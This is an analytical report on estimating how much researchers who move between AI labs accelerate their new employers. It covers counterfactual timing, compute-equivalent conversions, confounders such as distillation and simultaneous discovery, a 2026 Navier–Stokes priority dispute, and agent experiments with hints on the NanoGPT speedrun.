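# Measuring whether hired researchers accelerate their new AI employers

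## What it means for a hire to speed up a lab

The companies that build the most capable AI models hire many of their senior researchers from one another. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading labs as one tightly connected ecosystem, whose members compete for customers while hiring from the same small pool of people. People often assume that a researcher who changes employers brings knowledge that speeds up the new employer. This is plausible but hard to test, because it requires estimating how fast the new employer would have progressed without the hire.

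Noam Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI shows the difficulty. On June 17, 2026, Shazeer, who co-led the development of Google's Gemini models, said he was leaving for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and a team of his researchers back from his startup, Character.AI (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*). Observers had since credited him with a key role in helping Gemini close the gap on ChatGPT. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*, he was to lead OpenAI's research on architecture, the basic design of its models. Moyo (2026), in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had wanted to work with him for ten years and wrote that it would be "worth the wait".

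Suppose OpenAI releases a much better model in 2027. Shazeer might be responsible for some of the improvement, but OpenAI had its own researchers, computers and plans before he arrived, and it would have released better models anyway. The question is how much sooner the better model came because of him, and whether that was due to something he had learned at Google. In this report's terms, OpenAI is the hiring lab and Google is the source lab.

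### Acceleration as a gap between two dates

In this report, acceleration is how many months earlier a lab reaches a given capability than it would have without the hire. The capability must be defined in advance, for example as a particular score on a particular test. Let T₁ be the date the lab reaches that score, and T₀ the date it would have reached it without the hire. The acceleration is T₀ − T₁. If the lab reaches the score in March and would otherwise have reached it in July, the acceleration is four months. It can also be zero, or negative if the new researcher leads a team to pursue an approach that fails.

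Outsiders can determine T₁ at least roughly, though labs sometimes hold back finished models, which makes the release date later than the date that matters. Nobody can observe T₀, because it depends on what would have happened at the same lab without the hire. Statisticians describe every case as having two potential outcomes, one with the intervention and one without, only one of which occurs. All evidence about acceleration therefore depends on an estimate of T₀ and is only as good as that estimate.

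A hire's effect on a lab should be measured against what the lab would have done without that person. A lab that fails to hire one researcher will probably spend the money on another, or on more computers. It may also get the researcher's knowledge some other way, so a secret speeds the lab up only by the time that would have taken. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether labs with little computing power can compete, mentions gossip among researchers and reconstruction from public information alongside job moves. Its example of reconstruction is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. A defector who knew the full method on release day would have saved a team like that perhaps seven months in getting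 that far.

The answer also depends on which capability one picks. A single borrowed method may move a lab forward once, for example by three months. A researcher who makes the whole lab work 10% faster has an effect that grows over time. A result that would have taken a year comes about one month early, and one that would have taken three years comes more than three months early. Readers therefore learn little from a figure for acceleration unless they know which point in the lab's progress it applies to.

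### Four ways a hire can help

According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, the most coveted researchers offer not only the technical knowledge in papers or code but also judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other sought-after scientists. The judgment and experience are mostly general skills that a researcher would bring to any employer.

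Carried know-how is narrower. It is the unpublished knowledge of the source lab's methods that a researcher remembers, such as how the lab mixes its training data or which settings keep a very large training run from breaking down. Knowledge of what failed deserves separate treatment within this category, because a researcher who saw a promising idea fail at great expense can save the new employer that expense without revealing any method that works.

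Suppose a lab has ten candidate fixes for a training problem, only one of which works, and each takes two weeks to test. If the lab tries them one at a time in random order, it needs five and a half tests on average, or eleven weeks. A newcomer who knows the right answer saves nine weeks, because the lab needs only one test to confirm it. A newcomer who knows only that six of the ten fail leaves four to try, which takes five weeks on average and saves six. In this example, most of the benefit comes from knowing the failures alone. With enough computers, the lab could run all ten tests at once, and the same knowledge would then save computation but hardly any time. Nobody has published such figures for a real lab, but Epoch AI notes that most of the computing budget at AI labs goes to experiments, so this kind of knowledge could save a good deal.

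Finally, one or two key hires can help spur more hiring, and a major departure can spur further defections, according to Axios. Attracting other recruits could be the largest effect of a hire like Shazeer, and it would show up in other people's work rather than his.

Of these four, only the know-how about working methods and the knowledge of failures are transfers from the source lab. A researcher of equal ability and fame who had spent the previous five years at a university would bring the same general skill and attract much the same colleagues, but would know nothing of the source lab's unpublished work. The later recruits may carry secrets of their own, but that transfer should be attributed to them so that it isn't counted twice.

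Skill and know-how overlap. Good judgment about which ideas to pursue comes partly from having seen many ideas tried, and at a frontier lab most of those trials are confidential. A researcher who says "that won't scale" may be reasoning from general principles or remembering a confidential result from the source lab, and may not be able to tell which.

For the same reason, the total gain does not show how much came from skill and how much from secrets. A four-month acceleration could come entirely from the hire's skill or entirely from a single remembered recipe. The effects also multiply each other, since a recipe is more useful to someone who knows when to apply it. So even a perfect measurement of T₀ − T₁ would not show whether anything had passed from one lab to the other. That would require comparing researchers of similar ability who did and did not have access to the rival's work.

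### The hiring lab, the source lab and the field

When a researcher moves between labs, the new lab's gain does not imply an equal loss for the old one. The old lab keeps the know-how, as Google still knows whatever Shazeer knows about Gemini, but it loses the person. Axios points out that a research program depends on trust and on what its members have learned from working together for a long time, and that frequent departures can cut projects short and unsettle the people who remain.

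The pace of the field is a separate measure, which can reasonably be defined by when the first lab reaches a capability. Suppose the hiring lab would have reached a capability in September but, thanks to the hire, reaches it in June. The source lab would have reached it in May but, having lost a leader, also reaches it in June. A third lab, not involved in the move, reaches it in March either way. The hiring lab has gained three months and the source lab has lost one, but the field still has the capability in March.

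The example also shows that measuring one lab against the other can overstate acceleration. The hiring lab started four months behind the source lab and ended level with it, so the gap shrank by four months, but the hiring lab itself moved by only three.

Researchers move in both directions between rich labs and poorer ones, and a steady exchange of people could speed up every lab while leaving their relative positions about the same. Epoch AI remarks that if two labs benefit equally from the same trick, a tenfold gap in computing power between them stays a tenfold gap. The whole field could speed up this way if labs stopped repeating each other's failed experiments. A single move could also speed up the field if it gave a researcher more computers to work with, or slow it if the disruption at a leading lab outweighed the gain elsewhere.

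Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, make this distinction statistically. They compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad benchmark. They attributed the differences to training computation, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's efficiency, and a remainder specific to each model. Developer-specific effects accounted for 14 to 18% of the differences. Because of shared progress, a score achieved in late 2024 would have taken 7.5 times as much computation in early 2023. In this scheme, a secret that a researcher takes to one rival counts toward that rival's efficiency, and becomes shared progress once everyone has it. The study cannot isolate the effect of hires because it gives each developer one fixed level of efficiency for the whole period. If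 a lab improved halfway through because of a recruit, much of that improvement would end up in the remainder.

Shazeer's career includes both kinds of effect. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published the paper, so every lab could use the design. Whatever he remembers about Gemini is at first available only to OpenAI.

### From months to computation

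Months are a natural unit for a race, but researchers who study AI progress often measure it in computation, so the two need to be convertible. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation, which Mertens and colleagues use, is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of pieces of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion adjustable values trained on 10 trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

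More computation generally yields a more capable model. Better methods and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, and this reduction over time is called algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year, so a capability that took 600 units of computation last year would take about 100 now.

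The compute-equivalent gain measures the value of a single improvement as the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to estimate it. Researchers train a model with computation C and record its performance, then apply the improvement at the same C and record the new, higher performance. They then estimate C′, the computation that would have reached the higher performance without the improvement. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method needs five times the computation to catch up, the gain is 5. This figure applies only to the test used, and the same improvement may do little on other tests.

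The conversion follows directly. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, then after k months it has grown by a factor of g^(k/12), so a lead of k months in methods is worth

G = g^(k/12)

in computation. At sixfold a year, a lead of three months is worth 6^(3/12), or about 1.57. The lab that is ahead gets from its computers what its rival would get from 57% more. To go the other way, from a gain G to months, one solves for k:

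k = 12 × ln G / ln g

A tenfold gain at sixfold a year comes to 12 × 2.303 / 1.792, or about 15 months.

Both results depend heavily on g, which nobody knows well. Ho and colleagues estimate it at 6, with a range from 1 to 50, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | A three-month lead is worth | A tenfold gain is worth |
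|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.32 times the computation | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.57 times | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 2.78 times | 7 months |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at about 7.2, with a wide margin of error, and equates that with nearly two years of progress. This corresponds to efficiency growing about threefold a year. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the same gain would be worth only 13 months, so any given secret loses its value sooner when progress is fast.

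The formula converts a lead in methods into time, but a lab that lacks a method can also catch up by adding computers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A lab whose computation grows at that rate while its methods improve sixfold a year advances thirtyfold a year, and makes up a tenfold disadvantage in about eight months. The figure of fifteen months applies to a lab whose computing power stays constant. If the lab is expanding at the usual rate, the acceleration, measured as the difference between two dates, is closer to half of that.

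The other complication is that a method's value can depend on how much computing power a lab has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefit grows with the scale of training: the switch from older recurrent networks to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A secret like these would help a hiring lab with vast computing power more than one with little, even if the same person brought it to both.

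### Why the size of the effect matters

If much of what hires contribute is methods they remember, a lab cannot fully protect its secrets by securing its servers. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs* predicted that within a few years algorithmic secrets would matter more than a cluster of computers 10 or 100 times larger, which at sixfold a year means more than 15 or 31 months of progress. AI companies also act as though such information is valuable to competitors. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Uncertainty about how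 much hires contribute also complicates attempts to set the pace of AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that labs adopt common capability limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A lab that seems to be a year short of such a limit may be only eight months short after the right hire.

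## Other explanations for a lab's progress

Estimating T₀, the date a lab would have reached a capability without a hire, requires accounting for everything else that moved the lab forward in the same months. A confounder is anything other than the hire that could produce the same gain at the same time. AI labs have many confounders because their staff read the same papers and hear the same rumors, and the labs buy from some of the same companies and use one another's products. A hire can also look effective without bringing any new knowledge, because labs don't hire at random times.

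### Simultaneous discovery

A lab may be about to find a method by itself when a recruit arrives with it. In thousands of cases, people working independently have made the same scientific discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) notes that two sociologists had listed some 150 of these cases by 1922. He argues that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) had proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. One of his examples, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other people made the same discoveries.

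If Merton is right, a lab without a given secret will usually get it eventually, so a recruit who brings it mainly saves time. Suppose a lab searching alone would need 12 months on average to find a method, with the same chance of success every month. If five equally able labs search separately, the first will succeed after an average of 12/5 = 2.4 months. If that lab publishes, a recruit who brings the method to another lab on the first day saves it only 2.4 months on average. If every lab keeps the method secret, the recruit saves the full 12. An outsider who later sees all five labs using the method can't tell which found it themselves and which hired someone who knew it.

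Merton also acknowledged that the argument is limited because the record shows who succeeded but rarely how many people tried and failed, so nobody knows how many searchers it takes to make a discovery likely by a given date. He thought that others would eventually repeat a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them. By the same reasoning, a lab might need a large team to replace a star researcher, even if it could replace each thing the researcher knows.

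The best-known AI example is the compute-optimal, or "Chinchilla", scaling laws, which DeepMind published in March 2022. DeepMind found that as training computation increases, model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, beat an earlier DeepMind model that was four times larger and had used about the same computation. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them. If so, a researcher who left DeepMind for either lab shortly before publication might have added nothing by bringing one of the field's most valuable secrets, because the new employer already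 knew it.

The three labs may not have discovered the laws independently. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, and either lab may have learned the result from the other through staff moves or conversation.

Speculative decoding, which makes language models generate text faster, is better documented. Yaniv Leviathan and two colleagues at Google Research posted the method in November 2022, and a team at DeepMind posted nearly the same one about two months later. A small model drafts several words ahead, and the large model checks them in one pass. If the small model gave a word probability q and the large model gives it p, the system keeps the word with probability min(1, p/q). Otherwise it draws a replacement from the words that the large model gives a higher probability than the small model did. The text has exactly the same distribution as the large model's own, and both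 teams reported generating it at least twice as fast.

The two papers even share the same acceptance rule, but two competent teams could easily have arrived at it without copying, because it keeps as many drafted words as possible while leaving the distribution unchanged. However, both teams belonged to Google's parent company, so the case is weak evidence about rivals with no internal contact.

Researchers can collect many such pairs by looking for two papers that later papers habitually cite together in one parenthesis, since papers cited this way probably report the same idea. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes how the strategy scholar Michaël Bikard used this pattern to find 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The paired papers have similar wording, came out close together, and often appeared back to back in the same journal issue. Bikard's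 *Idea Twins* (2020) offers the list as a research tool, since the idea is roughly the same in both twins but its surroundings differ. Bikard and Marx's *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry* compares such twins and finds that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic discoveries made far from their field's centers of commercial research.

One could study hiring similarly by testing whether a lab adopts a twin discovery sooner when it has recruited from one of the two discoverers. But this approach requires both discoveries to be published, and the know-how a recruit brings is by definition unpublished. For a secret method, the most useful evidence would be the hiring lab's own dated experiments. If the lab was testing the method before the recruit arrived, the recruit did not introduce it.

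### Public results and the knowledge that something is possible

A lab can learn a lot from a rival's announcement alone. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the so-called reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The company hid most of that reasoning from users and did not publish its training recipe. But it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, and that results improved when the model had longer to think. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly which methods to try. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something can be done, others put serious effort into doing it too.

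Other labs followed quickly, as the dates of their first public reasoning models show.

| Lab | First public reasoning model | Weeks after o1 | Widely reported hires from OpenAI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, November 20, 2024 | 10 | None |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 28, 2024 | 11 | None |
| Moonshot | k1 visual reasoning model, December 16, 2024 | 14 | None |
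| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 19, 2024 | 14 | Tim Brooks (October 2024), who had worked on video |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 17, 2025 | 23 | Kyle Kosic, a founder in 2023, who had since returned to OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 24, 2025 | 24 | Its founders (2021); Jan Leike and John Schulman (2024) |

The three labs that followed o1 fastest had no widely reported hires from OpenAI, and the slowest had the most. If Anthropic had been the first to follow, many people would have credited Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who joined it the month before o1 came out. The table is good evidence that a lab could follow within months without such a hire.

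A late release is poor evidence that hires made no difference, because a release date mostly reflects when a company chose to ship. Epoch AI reports a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, five months before it released one. If that is true, Anthropic may have been the fastest lab to reimplement them. Former OpenAI staff could explain that speed, but so could Anthropic's own earlier work.

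DeepSeek trained R1, its full reasoning model, with a reinforcement-learning method it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. It also caught up without using more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published a description of the method and the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so any lab could study a working example. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out four and five weeks later, which is probably too soon for either to have started from DeepSeek's method, but labs that followed later in the year could have.

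AlphaFold 2 offers a better measure of how far skilled outsiders can get on hints. Academics nearly reproduced it in seven months, knowing that a single trained system went from related protein sequences to a finished structure, and knowing the general type of its main components. According to Epoch AI, they did not know the specific architecture, the formulas that scored errors during training, or the training techniques. DeepMind published those on July 15, 2021, the same day the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half the training computation and scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

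Someone who had left DeepMind with the full method could have helped close the remaining ten-point gap, although part of it may reflect computation or team size. A similar comparison would help assess hires between AI companies. Public information is enough to explain a hiring lab's progress if the lab reproduces only what a rival's announcements implied. If it also reproduces arbitrary details that no outsider could have inferred, it must have had another source of information.

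### Distillation, computers and shared suppliers

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, lets a lab acquire some of a rival's capabilities without learning how the rival produced them. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, with MiniMax allegedly collecting at least 10 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 per exchange, or about 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distill R1 into smaller models. The accusation comes from a competitor of all three companies, but the amount of data it describes would be enough to affect a lab's progress.

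Distillation can pass much of one model's ability to another. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 79.8%, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI concludes, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation may cut the computation a lab needs severalfold across a broad range of tasks. If better methods reduce the computation needed sixfold a year, a threefold saving is worth about seven months of progress. An observer who didn't know about the distillation could easily attribute that progress to a recruit.

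A model distilled from another may carry traces of it. Comparisons of the words and phrases that models use unusually often suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models may contain data from DeepSeek's. The pattern of scores across tests may be more informative, because distilled models tend to do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse on others, particularly those that require recalling many facts. Distillation also mainly helps a lab catch up, so it is a poor explanation for a lab overtaking the model it supposedly copied.

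Additional computation is a more ordinary explanation, and often a larger one. With methods improving sixfold a year, doubling a lab's training computation is equivalent to about 4.6 months of progress in methods (12 × ln 2 / ln 6). xAI started in 2023 with researchers from several leading labs and had a competitive model within two years. It also built one of the world's largest computing clusters in that time, so its speed does not show that the founders' knowledge was decisive. Epoch AI judges that Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size.

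A lab can directly test how much of its progress came from new computers by training a model on them with its old methods. Any improvement this doesn't explain came from better methods or data, though not necessarily from the recruit. Only the lab can run this test at full scale, so outsiders have to rely on estimates of training computation.

Rival labs also buy data from the same companies. Scale AI, which organizes people to write and grade training examples, worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta at the same time. After Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, OpenAI and Google reduced their work with it, reportedly in part because a supplier can see what its customers are working on. A supplier that learns from one customer which examples are useful can sell similar ones to others. If three labs buy the same new dataset of programming tasks in the spring, all three may improve at programming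 by the summer. If one of them also hired a well-known programming researcher, the hire will seem to explain that lab's progress. Evaluators can test for this by checking whether the supplier's other customers improved on the same tasks at the same time.

### Gossip and the Navier–Stokes dispute

Knowledge also spreads through conversation. Buck and Anders report that friends at one AI company are often a good source of gossip about another, and that researchers sometimes volunteer what seem to be important leaks. Rumors of OpenAI's reasoning work, under the name Q*, were circulating by November 2023, ten months before o1 was released. OpenAI had reportedly assumed, wrongly, that other companies already knew about the training method. DeepMind may have made the opposite mistake with Chinchilla, publishing as new a finding that two rivals already knew. People inside a lab can evidently misjudge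 what other labs know, so a recruit's impression of having brought something new is unreliable.

A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it is to separate gossip, leakage and independent discovery, even when both sides can date their work almost to the hour. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether they can "blow up", or predict infinite speeds from a smooth start. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, in a private collaboration. By August 22, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on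 the fluid. They had used several companies' AI models and, by Buckmaster's account, put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 100 AI agents proved blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof on September 5, using a smooth outside force as the pair's Euler proof did. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release on September 7, and that the proofs differ significantly.

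Buckmaster found the use of an outside force suspicious because he knew of hardly anyone else trying that route, and he doubted that a model would choose it within days from the problem statement alone. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he also disputed OpenAI's early description of the proof as needing very little human input. He says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on his Codex sessions. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

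The resemblance between the proofs doesn't establish where OpenAI got its method, because both groups could have taken it from public work. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from the pair's, but Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a similar method. Quanta Magazine writes that both groups relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing the outside-force approach for years. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called it one of the major promising approaches, which makes OpenAI's use of it less surprising than Buckmaster thought. OpenAI also says it assigned versions of the problem with and without an outside force to separate groups of agents, so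 no agent had to think of adding one.

Groups in this field can release related results at about the same time by coincidence. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that a third group had just released a "completely independent" result on the Euler question, a promising numerical candidate for a blowup that still lacked a rigorous proof.

It is harder for outsiders to determine whether OpenAI's models learned from the pair's data. OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine, it told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. That period includes August, when the pair obtained their main results, but not their work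 from earlier in the year. TNW reports that no independent process has tested either side's account of their private conversations. It says that knowing which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, knowing whether OpenAI could train on that data, and seeing the logs of OpenAI's agents would help settle the matter.

Even on OpenAI's account, the pair's work affected when OpenAI solved the problem. Sam Altman confirmed that the company tried because of the rumor that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. The rumor was false, but on this account it was enough to prompt a real solution within five days, without anyone passing on a method. Any leak of the pair's ideas would have been a further influence.

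The order of later results is also hard to interpret. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster had a proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force and, with Matei Coiculescu, one for Euler. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the Navier–Stokes proof as following one of the expected paths. But OpenAI had announced its own Euler result without an outside force ten weeks earlier, so the pair knew that such a proof existed, and nobody can say how long they would have needed without knowing that.

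No researcher changed employers in this dispute. The evidence is also better than it would be for most hires, because investigators could in principle examine the prompts, the stored drafts and the agents' messages, while a researcher's memories of a previous job leave no comparable record.

### Why labs that hire might have improved anyway

The remaining problems come from when labs hire and whom they attract, and would exist even if recruits knew nothing about their previous employers.

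The first explanation is a larger budget. A company that decides to compete seriously in AI spends more on computers, data and researchers at the same time, so hiring would predict progress across labs simply because both follow from money. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, the year of its largest hiring campaign, so the spending and the hires are both likely causes of the new model that followed. One check is whether spending and capability scores were already rising faster before the recruits arrived. A better check is to compare labs that expanded their computing power equally but hired different numbers of rivals' researchers.

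Many researchers also prefer to join a lab that is already doing well, which can offer better colleagues, more computing power and stock that may gain value. Epoch AI believes that the labs with the most computing power probably have the best talent too, and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. If the most sought-after researchers join the labs they expect to succeed, and they are good judges, their arrival will predict a lab's success even if it causes none of it.

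The lab's earlier scores help only partly, because a well-informed researcher may know about a strong model that the lab hasn't released. A more convincing comparison would use offers that failed for reasons unrelated to the lab's prospects, such as a visa refusal or a family's decision not to move. In those cases, the lab was equally attractive but did not get the person. If labs that lost recruits this way progressed as fast as labs that hired theirs, the hires were probably a sign of the labs' success rather than a cause of it.

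Labs also hire in response to failure, which creates a different error. A model's results depend partly on luck, such as a bad choice early in a long training run. A lab with an unusually poor result will tend to do better next time because the bad luck is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If r is the correlation between how far one model falls from the lab's usual trend and how far the next one does, then

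expected next gap = r × current gap

With r at 0.5, a lab whose latest model came out six months behind its usual trend should expect the next one to be only three months behind, even if it hires no one. If it hires a famous researcher between the two models, that person is likely to get credit for the improvement.

Meta also fits this pattern, since it began its hiring campaign shortly after its Llama 4 models were poorly received in April 2025. AI labs release too few major models for anyone to estimate r reliably. If a poor model reflects lasting trouble, such as the loss of a whole team, r is close to 1 and there is little natural recovery. Hiring can then look less effective than it was, because recruits who only stop a decline will seem to have achieved nothing. The best comparison is with labs that had similarly disappointing releases and did not hire.

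Several of these explanations can apply to the same lab in the same year, so ruling out one does not rule out the others. The table gives an example of each explanation and an observation that would help distinguish it from the effect of a hire.

| Explanation | AI example | Observation that would separate it from a hire effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous discovery | Chinchilla scaling laws, reportedly known at three labs | The lab's dated experiments show the method in use before the recruit arrived |
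| Public results and proof of possibility | Reasoning models after o1; RoseTTAFold after AlphaFold 2 | Labs without such hires follow just as fast, using only what was public |
| Distillation | Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Usage records, or the teacher's habits of wording, and weaker scores on untargeted tests |
| More computation | xAI's Grok 3 | The old methods, run on the new computers, give the same improvement |
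| Shared data suppliers | Scale AI's work for OpenAI, Google and Meta | The supplier's other customers improve on the same tasks at the same time |
| Gossip | Rumors of Q* before o1 | The lab changes direction after the rumor but before the recruit arrives |
| Hiring during expansion | Meta's spending in 2025 | Labs with equal growth in spending but fewer hires progress as fast |
| Researchers joining rising labs | The pull of OpenAI and Anthropic | Labs whose recruits fell through for unrelated reasons progress as fast |
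| Recovery after a bad result | Meta after Llama 4 | Labs with similar setbacks and no hires recover as much |

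## Experiments and insider estimates of what inside knowledge is worth

An experiment can avoid most of these confounders by keeping the researcher, the computers and the starting point the same and changing only what the researcher knows. No AI company has published such an experiment on human recruits. The closest equivalents use AI agents, which are models that write code, run it and revise it on their own. Agents are convenient because experimenters can start them from the same state many times and reveal a secret in only some of the runs. For people, the best available evidence comes from those who know the labs well, who estimate that inside knowledge is worth anywhere from a few months to several years of progress.

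### What a hint is worth to an AI agent

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Contestants train a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they set 21 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to less than 3. Some of their inventions also work for much larger models, notably Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training.

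The researchers turned 19 of the steps between records into tasks. An agent started with the program that held one record and tried to match the next. In some runs it got no hint. In others it got an outline of the code change, a description in ordinary prose, a short paper explaining the improvement, or a combination of these. The score was the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

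share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes and the new one 8, an agent that got down to 9 minutes would score 50%.

The team tested four models with five methods of searching for improvements and ran every combination three times, for a total of 6,840 runs. Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The table gives the average share recovered with hints, as a range across the five search methods.

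| Hint | o3-mini (OpenAI) | R1 (DeepSeek) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code outline | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| Outline and description | 27–38% | 20–28% | 12–24% | 9–30% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Each column covers a single model, so the differences between rows come from the information, not the model's ability. For o3-mini, the strongest performer, the code outline at least doubled the share of the improvement it recovered. But its best average with every hint was 46%, so even with a detailed account of the answer, the agent missed more than half of the improvement.

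o3-mini usually did about twice as well when its hint was the outline as when it was the prose or the paper, and adding the longer explanations to the outline generally made its results worse. R1 tended to do worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code, whereas without a hint it often left the program alone. If people are at all like o3-mini in this, a recruit who remembers an exact procedure is worth much more than one who remembers the general idea. But recruits can't lawfully take the source lab's code, and exact settings are harder to remember than an idea.

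Know-how may also lose value away from the code it was developed for. In a separate experiment, o3-mini had all three hints but had to build each improvement on its own earlier program. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human contestants' program, it recovered about 60% of the second. A recruit has a similar problem, because a method tuned to the source lab's software has to work with the hiring lab's. But the drop is probably steeper than a competent lab would experience, because o3-mini's program also contained its own earlier mistakes.

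All four models date from early 2025, and current agents are much better programmers. Better agents would make better use of a hint, but they would also find more of the improvements without one, so a hint could now be worth more or less. The models may also have seen some of the records during training, so even the runs without hints may have been partly informed. Because every agent had a fixed number of attempts, the scores don't measure acceleration, which is how much longer an uninformed agent would have needed to reach the same result.

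### Rediscovering a recent training method

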